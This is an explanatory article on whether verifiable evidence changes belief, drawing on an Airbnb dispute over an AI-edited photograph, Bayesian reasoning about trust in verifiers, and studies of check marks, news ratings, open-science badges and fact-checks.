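# Does making evidence verifiable change what people believe?

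## What does it mean for evidence to be verifiable, and when should it change a mind?

Evidence is verifiable if someone other than its presenter can check its origin, integrity or truth. For example, an auditor can compare a company's accounts with the bank's records, a digital signature on a photograph can be checked, and a newspaper can trace a politician's statistic to its source. The verifier is the person, organization or system that runs the check and reports the result. Few readers run checks themselves, and most see only the verifier's report, often as a badge or short label. Researchers in psychology, political science and computing have run many experiments on how these reports affect belief.

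In 2026, an Airbnb host in Hobart, Tasmania, asked the company to charge a French guest for a blocked toilet, submitting a photograph of a bathroom with water across the floor. The guest had left two days earlier and had since given the host a one-star review. He doubted the picture and posted it online, where Reddit users reportedly found Google's SynthID watermark, an invisible mark that Google's AI image tools leave in their output (IBTimes UK, *Airbnb Traveller Hit With A$1,700 Damage Claim*, 2026). The Australian broadcaster ABC then ran the image through Google's own detector and found that Google's tools had created or edited it.

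ABC also looked into the host's two invoices, $1,500 for removing a "foreign object" and $255 for cleaning. Neither firm matched a real business, the registration numbers were invalid and emails bounced, according to *המארח ב-Airbnb דרש כסף על סתימה באסלה* (2026), an account of the investigation by the Israeli news site mako. Airbnb rejected the claim and refunded the guest. But these checks didn't settle whether the toilet had ever blocked. The host still had screenshots of messages in which another person in the house complained that the guest had left the toilet dirty, which the guest denies.

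### What a check can establish

A check can show who made a record, that nobody has altered it since, or that its content is true. People confuse the three, which causes much of the trouble with verification badges and signed files.

Authentication means showing that a record is what its presenter claims it to be. It can establish who made the record and that nobody has altered it, but not that its contents are true. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, a party in an American court must offer enough evidence that an item is what the party claims, and the parties then dispute what it proves. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton report on journalism and AI, gives the example of a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. An investigator may prove that the photograph is real without showing that the object in it is a piece of an Iranian missile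 that fell there on the day in question. For that, the reporters on the story had to ask weapons experts.

Content Credentials are an open standard for attaching a signed record of a file's provenance, its origin and editing history, to the file itself. According to C2PA, the coalition behind the standard, the credentials show that the provenance data are well-formed, that nobody has tampered with them and that the signer is on a known list of trusted signers, but not whether the data are true. If a photographer entered the wrong town before signing, the credential would still be valid. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of the available methods, recommend judging each method by the claim it can support. They distinguish between origin, factual truth, attribution and authorisation (whether the people or material in an image were used with permission),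 and add that a valid credential can support a chain of custody without establishing that the depicted event took place.

The SynthID result in Hobart needs the same care. "Created or edited" covers both an invented flood and a real photograph that someone had brightened with an AI tool. Jia and colleagues suggest that an image should count as synthetic only if the AI step changed the property in question, which for the Airbnb claim is the water on the floor. Even a faked image would not prove the claim false, since a host whose toilet really had overflowed, and who had taken no picture, might fake one.

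A check can also be much better at detecting fakes than at confirming that something is genuine. In July 2026 a false photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread on social media, and detection tools caught it by its watermark. His office then released an authentic photograph. Some tools found no trace of AI in it and others reported a low probability, but none could prove it genuine (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026, *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*). A watermark is strong evidence that an AI tool was involved, but a missing one is weak evidence that the image came from a camera, because many fakes never had a watermark or have lost it. Detectors that look for traces of AI in the image itself can also be unreliable. One in the comparison by Jia and colleagues was right on 89.6 per cent of images overall but on 64.3 per cent of those that had been re-digitised,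 for example by photographing a screen.

### What a check can move

Verification done well can change a reader's mind in several ways. It can change belief in the specific claim, here that this guest blocked this toilet. It can change trust in the source, here the host, and so the weight given to everything else the host has submitted. If a photograph is found to be forged, Airbnb has a reason to look harder at the screenshots, even though no one has tested them. Verification can also change a wider conclusion, such as the view that hosts often cheat their guests, or that photographs no longer prove anything. Researchers use the term "spillover" for a change in a wider attitude that follows from correcting one specific claim.

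Belief in a claim can change without a change in the attitudes connected to it. A voter may accept that a politician misquoted a crime figure, yet think no worse of the politician and hold the same view of crime as before. This is not necessarily irrational, because one wrong figure may be a small part of the grounds for the wider view. Whether a check "worked" therefore depends on which belief or attitude is being measured. A large change in belief about a claim in an experiment is no reason to expect a change in the attitude behind it.

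### How studies measure belief and trust

Most of the evidence comes from randomised experiments. Researchers randomly assign participants to see the same claim with or without a badge, label or correction, then ask everyone how believable the claim is. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce is an effect of the badge, label or correction.

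*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (July 2026) is typical in design, though it tested briefings on misinformation tactics rather than a check on a record. The experiment began with 851 people in five groups, who rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7. The main outcome was discernment, the gap between a person's average rating of true claims and of false ones. The researchers registered this outcome before collecting data so that they could not choose a flattering one later. In the two groups with the longest lessons on tactics, 15 per cent of people dropped out, against 8 per cent elsewhere. If the people who left were more impatient or sceptical than those who stayed, the remaining groups were no longer alike, which could distort the comparison between them.

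Discernment matters because belief in false claims can fall without people getting better at telling true from false. If a warning label lowers the average rating of false claims from 4 to 3 and of true claims from 5 to 4, people have become more suspicious of both, and the gap is still one point. Rating everything as accurate cannot raise discernment either, as *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) notes in explaining its choice of measure. The same study measured willingness to share false claims separately, since a correction may change what people believe without changing what they share.

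The choice of false items also matters. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026) compared the credibility of accurate and out-of-context news posts. The out-of-context posts typically set a real picture beside a misleading story, so authenticating the picture alone would do little against them.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert results into an effect size, written d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a label lowers the average by 0.3, then d is 0.2. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the label gives a lower rating than about 58 per cent of the people who did not, compared with 50 per cent if the label had no effect.

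Trust is harder to measure than belief in a claim. Researchers usually ask people how far they trust someone or something, but the answers do not always match what people do. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) compared answers with behavior in representative samples totaling 7,236 people from six countries. Each participant answered a standard survey question on whether most people can be trusted. Each also received ten units of money and could send any part to an anonymous stranger. The researchers tripled whatever was sent, and the stranger could return some of it or none. People who expressed more trust in the survey tended to send more money, so the question does measure something real. But the best predictor of sending was generosity in a separate game where the recipient could return nothing, so part of what looks like trust in the first game is kindness.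 Trust in strangers also differs from trust in a newspaper or a fact-checker.

Studies of automated aids give a more mixed picture. A behavioural measure of trust in these studies might be how often people change their answer when the aid contradicts them. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites several experiments in which such behaviour did not match what people said about their trust, and some in which the two agreed closely. Researchers still mostly rely on questionnaires. Of the 33 studies reviewed in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, 24 measured trust by self-report alone. In public health, *Trust, trust repair, and public health* examined 40 reports and found that 65 per cent of their trust measures had not been validated, meaning nobody had tested whether the questions measured what they were supposed to. A finding that a badge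 "raised trust" by a fraction of a point therefore deserves less weight than a finding of the same size about belief in a claim.

### When a check should change a mind

None of these measurements settles how far people ought to move. For that a standard is necessary, and the usual one is Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability that governs how evidence should revise a belief. It is simplest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

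**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds that the claim is true by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose that in a dispute like the one in Hobart, an adjudicator who has not yet seen any photograph thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the guest flooded the bathroom. The odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the claim is true, an honest host produces a genuine photograph of the flood with probability 0.5, since people do not always take one. If it is false, a genuine photograph that seems to support it turns up with probability 0.05, perhaps left over from an earlier leak. A dishonest host produces a forged photograph with probability 0.5 whether the claim is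 true or false.

The adjudicator receives a photograph. If they were sure it came from a camera, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10, which would raise the odds to 2.5 and belief to 0.71. But the adjudicator thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the host's pictures are genuine, so the probability of seeing the photograph averages over hosts whose pictures are genuine and hosts whose pictures are not. If the claim is true, that probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the claim is false, it is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.275. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.5 ÷ 0.275, about 1.8, and belief rises from 0.20 to only 0.31.

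A verifier then examines the photograph and declares it genuine. If the adjudicator trusts the verifier and raises the 50 per cent to 99, the same calculation gives a belief of 0.70. If the adjudicator doubts the verifier and raises it only to 60, the belief is 0.35.

| Trust that the record is genuine | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.31 |
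| 60% | 2.2 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 0.57 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 0.71 |

An adjudicator's doubt about a verifier can be expressed as the share of forgeries they suspect the verifier passes. Suppose the adjudicator is 50 per cent confident that a photograph is genuine, and the verifier passes every genuine photograph. A pass raises that confidence to 99 per cent if the adjudicator thinks the verifier also passes one forgery in 99, but only to 60 per cent if they suspect it passes two in three. Two verifiers can therefore have different effects on the adjudicator's confidence even if they run the same test on the same file.

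Belief also rises faster at high levels of trust. Going from 50 to 60 per cent trust adds about 0.04 to belief, while going from 90 to 99 per cent adds 0.13. This is because, when the claim is false, forgeries are so much more common than genuine photographs that even a small share of them spoils the evidence. The journalists Schellmann and Kshirsagar consulted complained that a detector's 70 per cent confidence score did not help them. Their complaint is partly justified, since in this example 70 per cent trust leaves the claim more likely false than true.

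The trust figures in the table are the adjudicator's estimates before allowing for what the photograph shows. A surprising record is itself a reason for suspicion. In the example, an honest host would produce such a picture 14 per cent of the time overall and a forger 50 per cent, so once the picture arrives, the chance that it is genuine falls from 50 per cent to about 22. Noor and Yang (2026) give the general theory in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. They take the conditions that characterise Bayesian updating and drop the requirement that only the ratio of the likelihoods, and not their absolute size, should matter. They prove that a person who meets the remaining conditions must behave like a Bayesian who blends the stated source of the evidence with some alternative source, as the adjudicator does.

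Their example is a text message from a sibling's number asking for money. If the sibling texts all the time, the message is probably real. If the sibling nearly always phones, the same message suggests a scam, even though the sibling's need would make a text more likely by the same factor in both cases. The effect is large in the photograph example. If genuine photographs were ten times rarer, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.005, the ratio would still be 10, but belief would reach only 0.21 at 50 per cent trust, compared with 0.58 at 99 per cent. The rarer photograph needs a more trusted check to bring belief to the same level. People do seem to reason somewhat like this. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed (2026) in which participants changed their beliefs less, on average, when they saw a signal that was rarer under both possibilities, with the ratio held fixed.

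Authenticating a record cannot make it relevant. Suppose the host submits a photograph of the front door, with a flawless signature proving when and where the host took it. The host would be equally likely to have that picture whether or not the guest flooded the bathroom, say with probability 0.5 in each case. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, so the odds stay at 0.25 and belief stays at 0.20, even at 100 per cent trust. The flood photograph can raise belief to at most 0.71 for the same reason, since checking a record can at best let people use the evidence it already contains. Someone who wants to go further has to check the claim itself, for instance by asking the plumber.

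All this makes experimental results harder to interpret than they look. Participants rate claims on a scale from 1 to 7, which is not a probability, and researchers seldom ask what they believed about the verifier beforehand. An adjudicator who goes from 0.31 to 0.35 after a sound check has followed Bayes' rule exactly, but in a table of results looks the same as someone whose motivated reasoning led them to dismiss the check because its conclusion was unwelcome.

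## Do verification badges make people believe a message?

The best-known verification badge is the blue check mark that Twitter, now X, introduced in 2009 after a rise in impostor accounts. Until late 2022 it meant that the platform had confirmed, from a government ID, that a well-known person or organisation ran the account. Twitter did not check what the account posted. Ratings of news sites also describe the source rather than the message, as do the badges that journals put on papers whose authors have shared their data. Readers still have to work out what such a mark implies about the message.

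### Check marks on unfamiliar accounts

Earlier research had shown that people believe a website's content because the browser's padlock shows a secure connection. Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues therefore had reason to expect that a check mark would make people believe a message, which they tested in *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (2019). They found no effect in a 2017 experiment with 748 people, and ran a larger one with 2,041 people in 2018 to make sure. The participants were Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

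Each person in the second study saw one mock tweet with Twitter's check mark, the words "Verified account", or neither. The tweet was a positive or negative restaurant review, a warning about bacteria in soda fountains, a report linking heavy coffee drinking to heart disease, or a forecast of higher grocery prices. The coffee tweet came from either "Mark Shields, MD" or "Mark Shields". The researchers invented all the accounts and avoided topics that might trigger political loyalties.

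The researchers first asked participants whether they were now more or less likely to act on the tweet, for example by eating at the restaurant or changing their coffee drinking, and how likely they were to share the information. They didn't ask at first whether the tweet was believable, because people tend to give the answer they think a researcher wants. Of those who saw either mark, 53.4 per cent said they were more likely to act on the tweet, against 51.2 per cent of those who saw none. The odds ratio for the check mark, which compares the odds of a higher answer with and without it, was 1.07 (1 means no difference), with a confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.31. The top of that range corresponds to a d of about 0.15, so the mark may have had a small effect but not a large one. There was no significant effect on sharing either.

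Vaidya and colleagues conclude that most users can tell authenticity from credibility. When they asked people what a verified account was, 74.3 per cent gave a correct definition and only 5.9 per cent said that such accounts were more trustworthy. When explaining their decision, 1.4 per cent mentioned the verification mark and 70.7 per cent mentioned the tweet's content. Inattention is another possible explanation, since only 57.1 per cent could later say whether their tweet had carried a mark, but people who had noticed it answered much like people who had not.

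I would put more weight on the invented accounts.

The accounts were unknown, and a reader who has never heard of Mark Shields learns little from a badge confirming that he wrote a post about coffee. The badge's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, like that of the signed photograph of the front door in the Airbnb example. Vaidya and colleagues note that the badge could matter more for an author people know. The measure is also crude, since someone who drinks one cup of coffee a day can believe the warning and have no reason to change.

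Another experiment, using the accounts of news organisations, also found that people paid little attention to Twitter's verification badge, even when they had little other information. They relied more on how ambiguous the account was and on whether it matched their own politics. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) found that counts of likes and shares had no reliable effect on how accurate people thought news headlines were.

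The main contrary evidence comes from self-reports. In an older questionnaire by Morris and colleagues, people said the mark weighed heavily in their judgement of tweets, but this shows only what people think influences them. Vaidya and colleagues also found that after they drew attention to the mark, 36.9 per cent of those who had reported no influence reported some.

Job titles may work differently. In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), people from 27 countries rated posts on X as more credible when the sender's display name included a professional title, and the title accounted for about a tenth of the variation in ratings. The "MD" in the coffee tweet made no difference. One likely reason is that the 2026 experiment asked about credibility and the earlier one about behaviour. The titles raised credibility ratings even though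 they were unverified, since anyone can type one into a display name.

### What a paid check mark certifies

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and on 9 November the company began selling the check mark to anyone for about $8 a month, without checking who they were. Impostors bought it, and Twitter paused sales two days later. When sales resumed in December, buyers had to confirm a phone number. Until April 2023 the old and new marks looked identical on a post. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, started selling a badge in February 2023 but still checked buyers' IDs.

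Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024), in *I can say I’m John Travolta…but I’m not John Travolta*, traced these changes and then surveyed 1,600 American adults. Each participant saw two posts that contradicted each other. In one pair, two accounts claimed to be the same police department, and one reported a bomb threat that the other called false. In the other pair, two doctors disagreed about coffee. The researchers put a badge on one randomly chosen account in each pair.

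Of the participants, 43.9 per cent thought the badged account was more likely to be right, 24.1 per cent thought the other account was, and 32.1 per cent thought it could be either. The first two figures would have been about equal if the badge had made no difference. The badge therefore swayed some people here, probably because they had to choose between two similar sources and had little other information to base the choice on.

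The platform made no difference, with 43.8 per cent favouring the badged account on Twitter and 44.0 per cent on Facebook. Many participants knew that the badges differed, but they seem not to have used this knowledge when judging the posts. When asked what verification involved, 54.2 per cent of the Facebook group said that the platform confirmed identity, compared with 25.1 per cent of the Twitter group. In the Twitter group, 56.0 per cent mentioned payment.

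Powers and colleagues then gave each participant an invented verification policy and asked about the same two posts again.

| Rule in the invented policy | Favoured the badged account | Found the policy acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID | 78.0% | 60.0% |
| Phone or email only | 72.0% | 46.9% |
| Well-known accounts only | 80.8% | 58.5% |
| Open to anyone | 69.3% | 48.4% |
| Free | 76.8% | 64.0% |
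| Paid | 73.2% | 43.1% |

Requiring ID and limiting badges to well-known accounts made the badged post more credible. Requiring payment annoyed people but had no statistically significant effect on credibility. Under every policy, support for the badged account was far above the original 43.9 per cent. Part of that rise probably came from the questions, which made people think about the badge. Powers and colleagues warn that an impostor could get the same benefit by pointing to their own badge.

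More recent work on the paid mark mostly concerns law and reach. In December 2025 the European Commission accused X of deceiving users by selling the mark without any assurance about who was behind an account (The News International, 2026, *US seeks to join Elon Musk’s legal fight against €120m EU fine*). Regulators called this a deceptive design that could expose people to scams (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct its breaches (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*), but X is still asking a court to annul the €120m fine. The case concerns what the mark could lead users to think and does not measure how many were misled.

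The mark can also affect how many people see a post. Twitter began giving priority to posts from verified accounts in January 2023. Samyn and Rossetti (2026), in *Renting credibility*, written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, see this priority as the real danger. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found the author's verification status among the information that X's published code attaches to posts, but X has not released the models that rank posts, so outsiders cannot tell how large the advantage is now. A paid badge may therefore spread a false message widely even if it doesn't make the message more believable to any reader.

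### Ratings of news outlets

Journalists at the company NewsGuard score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and discloses its owner. NewsGuard's browser extension puts a green shield beside links to sites that score 60 or more and a red one beside the rest, with separate colours for satire and user-generated content. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) tested the extension in people's ordinary browsing. In May and June 2020, the researchers offered a random half of an American survey panel an incentive to install it.

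Three to four weeks later, 3,337 people answered a second survey, and 968 had also agreed to share their browsing records. The extension did not measurably change which news sites people visited, how much they trusted the media, or whether they believed false claims then circulating about Covid-19 and Black Lives Matter. The study was large enough to rule out even small average effects, above a d of roughly 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for browsing. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many people installed the extension, 95 per cent in one place and 57 per cent in another. Even if only 57 per cent installed it, the effect on users' attitudes is unlikely to exceed a d of 0.12.

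Most participants had little to gain from the shields. More than 65 per cent had visited no unreliable news site in the weeks before the study, and the average score of the news people read was already 87.6. Among the tenth of participants with the worst news diets, the average score rose by 5.4 per cent while the extension was active and by 8.6 per cent in the two weeks after its free version ended. The researchers examined many subgroups, had not planned this comparison in advance, and call it only suggestive.

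Aslett and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which expert ratings beside a mock article did change how true its claim seemed. In their own study, people judged the claims in a survey, with no shield beside them. A rating may affect how people judge an article while they are looking at it without changing what they believe weeks later.

### Open-science badges

Some journals put badges on papers whose authors shared their data or materials, or registered their plans before collecting data. *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* (Schneider, Rosman and colleagues, 2021) compared papers with badges, papers that visibly lacked them, and papers that gave no badge information. The published version (2022) covers 270 student teachers, 250 social scientists and 257 members of the public. Badges raised trust among the student teachers and scientists. Among the public, the data did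 not support any gain from an awarded badge over no badge information, which suggests that visibly missing badges accounted for most of the effect.

Later results are mixed. Rosman and colleagues (2022) found that open practices raised trust in two samples of the German public, though less consistently in their experiment than in their survey. In *Trust in (open) science* (SIPS, 2025), a talk at a psychology conference, researchers proposed that the effects may be weak because people don't know what the practices mean. They were trying to explain why people say they trust open research more, yet experiments had found no effect on trust in specific studies.

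In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by first making participants pass a comprehension test on the terms. Lay participants then rated their confidence in studies at 60.45 out of 100 if the summary said the study was preregistered, and at 60.44 if it did not. People with doctorates gave 57.91 and 55.04 respectively, a difference too small to count as evidence of an effect. Sample size mattered much more, with lay confidence at 68.39 for studies of about 1,000 people and 52.51 for studies of about ten. Wiechert and colleagues also cite three experiments by Song and colleagues in which both academics and the public rated open research as more reliable, so the question is still open.

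Readers may have good reason to ignore an open-data badge. The badge certifies that the data are available, but Temple University's *Evaluating the Success of Open Data Badges* reports that a worrying share of badged studies could not be reproduced. The badge's clearest effect may be on authors. At the journal *Psychological Science*, the share of papers reporting open data rose from 1.5 per cent in early 2012 to 39.4 per cent in early 2015, after the journal introduced badges in 2014 (*What incentives increase data sharing in health and medical research?*). That comparison had no randomised control group, so other changes may have contributed.

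### When a badge has an effect

A badge that confirms identity should matter most when the truth of a message depends on who sent it, as with the two police accounts. Suppose one is genuine, the other is an impostor, and only one has a badge. With strict ID checks, a genuine account might have a badge with probability 0.8 and an impostor with probability 0.02 (all these numbers are invented). The odds that the badged account is genuine are then (0.8 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 × 0.2) = 196, so a reader should be more than 99 per cent confident that it is. If anyone with a phone can buy a badge, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.3. The odds then fall to (0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5), or about 2.3, and the reader should be only 70 per cent confident.

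The doctors' case is different because both can be who they say they are, but one must still be wrong about coffee. Participants' answers fit this distinction. The odds of leaning further towards the badged account were 1.56 times as high for the police posts as for the doctors' posts, and 4.13 times as high once people had read a verification policy.

Even a cue that raises confidence in a source may not change decisions based on it. Participants in the study by Wiechert and colleagues read about a criminal case in which the defence cited research on unreliable memory, then judged how likely the suspect was to be guilty. A larger sample in the cited research made participants more confident in it but had no reliable effect on their judgements of guilt, which stayed near the middle of the scale. Those who trusted the research more were no more inclined to think the suspect innocent. This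 could be reasonable, since a sound study showing that leading questions distort memory does not establish that they distorted this witness's memory.

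## Do fact-checks change beliefs, and does the change last?

A fact-check judges the claim itself, usually with reasons, so it should change belief more directly than a verification badge does. Researchers have tested this in many experiments, mostly with articles by professional fact-checkers (a later section covers checks by AI systems). For much of the 2010s, though, people worried that fact-checks did harm.

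### The backfire effect

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published experiments in which students read mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, some with a correction and some without. In one article, President George W. Bush seemed to suggest that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003, and the correction cited an official report that had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who read the article without it. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

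Larger experiments have mostly failed to find a backfire effect. The political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested corrections on 63 issues. Accuracy improved significantly on more than 96 per cent of them, and no correction backfired. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) summarises that work and reports eight further experiments, run with 17,629 people in the last two months of the 2020 American election. These used real posts, videos and fake news articles, along with PolitiFact's fact-checks of them. The fact-check significantly reduced belief in the false claim in 20 of 24 tests and increased it in none.

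The original result may have been a fluke. If a small experiment compares several political groups on several issues, some group will occasionally move the wrong way by chance. In 2021 Nyhan himself published *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions*. *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, which he and Reifler wrote with Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, calls backfire exceedingly rare.

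A second version of the worry was that, because a correction has to repeat the myth, people might later remember the myth and forget that it was false. Advisers therefore told journalists and teachers to repeat false claims as little as possible. But *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* traces the only clear demonstration to an unpublished manuscript about a flyer of myths and facts on the flu vaccine. After 30 minutes, readers misremembered a substantial proportion of the myths as facts. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) gave people corrections of claims they had never heard, and found no backfire immediately or a week later. There was a hint of backfire among people who had reason to be sceptical of the correction, but on only one of two measures.

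### How much belief changes

In autumn 2020, Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks at the same time in Britain, Argentina, South Africa and Nigeria, on topics including Covid-19, crime, the economy and local politics. For each claim, participants saw nothing, the false claim alone, or the false claim followed by the fact-check, and then rated their belief on a five-point scale. Those who read the fact-check believed the claim less than those who saw the claim alone, by at least 0.59 points. Seeing the claim alone raised belief by less than 0.07 points compared with seeing nothing.

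Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, initiated this study and had an obvious interest in the result. George Washington University's *New International Study Shows Fact Checks Significantly Reduce Belief in Misinformation* (2021) lists it among the partners. However, the polling companies Ipsos MORI and YouGov collected the data, and the result is consistent with other work. The drop of 0.59 points is about 15 per cent of the scale's full range. In the 2020 election experiments, the average drop was 10.5 points on a 100-point scale that combined people's answers with how sure they were of them.

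In those experiments, the false claim alone raised belief by 4.3 points, so people who saw both the claim and the fact-check ended up about 6 points less convinced than people who saw neither. This is probably because many participants had already seen the claim online, and the fact-check also reduced their existing belief in it.

All these figures describe people who read a fact-check because a researcher showed it to them. PolitiFact's articles about false claims that favored Republicans drew an average of 138,971 page views in eight weeks, in an election in which more than 150 million people voted. Lavigne and colleagues found that most Trump supporters saw little content of any kind about election fraud around the 2020 and 2022 elections. A fact-check may therefore have a tiny effect on the public even if it has a substantial effect on each reader.

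### Corrections by other users

Many people are more likely to see a correction in the comments under a post than on a fact-checker's website. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) tested such comments with 1,000 people in each of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Each participant rated nine real Facebook posts about Covid-19, six of them false. One group saw no comments, a second saw a short comment debunking each of four false posts, and a third saw the same comments with a link to a fact-check by a news organisation such as the BBC or Reuters.

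The comments reduced belief in the false posts, and willingness to share them, by 0.01 to 0.17 points on a four-point scale. Most of these reductions were not statistically significant. The effects were smallest in the United Kingdom, where participants hardly believed the posts to begin with, so their ratings could not fall much.

Adding the link made no significant difference. Across the three countries, it lowered belief by a further 0.05 points, which could easily be chance. The links were hard to miss, since Facebook displayed the fact-check's headline and source under the comment. But participants could not click on them, so the experiment tested whether seeing that evidence exists helps, not whether reading it does.

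### The dispute over science misinformation

In 2023 the psychologists Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, on correcting false claims about science. They concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, not successful. After they corrected some coding errors, the average effect was d = 0.11 (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26), based on 75 studies and 245 effects. Taken at face value, this contradicts the experiments above. In a reply titled *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) attributed the null result to "inappropriate pooling of two distinct effect types".

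Corrections reduce the influence of misinformation but don't eliminate it. The correction effect is the difference between people who saw only the misinformation and people who saw the misinformation and then a correction. The persistence effect is the difference between people who saw both and people who saw neither. *Does truth matter to voters?* gives an example of persistence from an experiment in which participants read that police suspected Aboriginal Australians of robbing a liquor store, and later that police no longer did. Most remembered the retraction, but when asked why the shop owner had trouble understanding the robbers, some said that the robbers spoke an Aboriginal language, which the report had never mentioned.

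Chan and Albarracín reversed the sign of the persistence effect, combined it with the correction effect, and called the result the debunking effect. For example, suppose that people rate their belief in a false claim from 0 to 100. Those who have never seen the claim average 30, and those who have just seen it average 70. The numbers are invented, and the last column is a simple average of the two before it.

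| Belief after the correction | Correction effect | Persistence effect, reversed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (no change) | 0 | −40 | −20 |
| 50 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | −10 | +10 |
| 30 (misinformation fully undone) | 40 | 0 | +20 |

The combined figure is zero when the correction removes exactly half of what the misinformation added. A correction that lowers belief by 20 points out of a possible 40 therefore scores zero, even though it partly worked. In *Meaningless Means #4*, a blog post criticising the paper, the behavioural scientist Simmons (2025) compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect.

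Chan and Albarracín estimate d = 0.39 for the correction effect (0.28 to 0.50) and −0.34 for the reversed persistence effect (−0.55 to −0.12). If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that about 65 per cent of people who saw only the misinformation believed the false claim more strongly than the average person who saw a correction. Simmons got somewhat larger figures, 0.48 and −0.39, with a model that allows for several effects from the same study. He warns against citing any of these averages because the studies differ so much.

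In their published reply, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend combining measures of correction and persistence. Only 28 per cent of the experiments measured both effects, they argue, so using one alone would have discarded much of the data. They add that meta-analyses are meant to combine different measures. They also argue that the combined data looked balanced, while each measure alone showed signs of publication bias, the tendency of some results to go unpublished. Weak corrections seemed to be missing from studies of correction, and cases where little misinformation survived seemed to be missing from studies of persistence.

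The third argument is weaker than it seems, because two biased sets of results with opposite gaps can look balanced when combined. The missing studies are a good reason to suspect that 0.39 is too high, but they do not make the combined figure a better measure of whether corrections lower belief.

The two sides therefore disagree little about the data. Both accept that corrections of science misinformation reduce belief in it but leave some of its influence. They disagree about whether the headline number should be used to judge if corrections help or if they remove all of the misinformation's influence, and about how readers will interpret "not successful". When Simmons raised the point, Chan and Albarracín answered that their estimate should not be read as showing that corrections have no success, "just that they do not fare well against the misinformation". They still think correction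 works less well for science than for other topics.

Researchers disagree about how many readers the meta-analysis misled. Of the same 52 papers, Butler and colleagues counted 18 that cited it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect, while Chan and Albarracín counted six. In *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) reproduced the main result from the original data and code, but it became statistically significant under some other methods of combining the studies. The correction effect is the relevant figure for whether a check changes belief, and it is moderate in size.

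### How fast the effect fades

An effect measured a minute after someone reads a fact-check is weak evidence of what they will believe next month, so researchers contact participants again. The delay creates an ethical problem, because people who saw only misinformation could be left with a false belief for two weeks. Before the first survey ended in the 2020 election experiments, the researchers told everyone in that group that the claim was false, so the later comparisons are between people who saw the false claim with its fact-check and people who saw neither.

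Porter and Wood recontacted participants in three of their four countries after about two weeks. The gain in accuracy was still detectable on 11 of 17 issues, and about 40 per cent of the original effect remained. With Yamil Velez, they later ran similar experiments on vaccine claims (*Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*) and found that 39 per cent of the effect remained after two weeks.

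A less encouraging result comes from *Correcting campaign misinformation* (Horvath, Stevens and colleagues, 2024), which tested a fact-check during the 2017 British general election. The fact-check addressed the claim that migrants from the European Union had put the National Health Service under unprecedented pressure. The 1,841 participants saw it attributed to an independent fact-checker, the left-leaning *Guardian* or the right-leaning *Daily Telegraph*. The source made little difference overall, though people who had voted to leave the EU tended to resist the *Guardian* version. The fact-check improved accuracy by 0.19 to 0.30 points on a five-point scale. An average of 16 days later, the differences were between −0.02 and 0.06 points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

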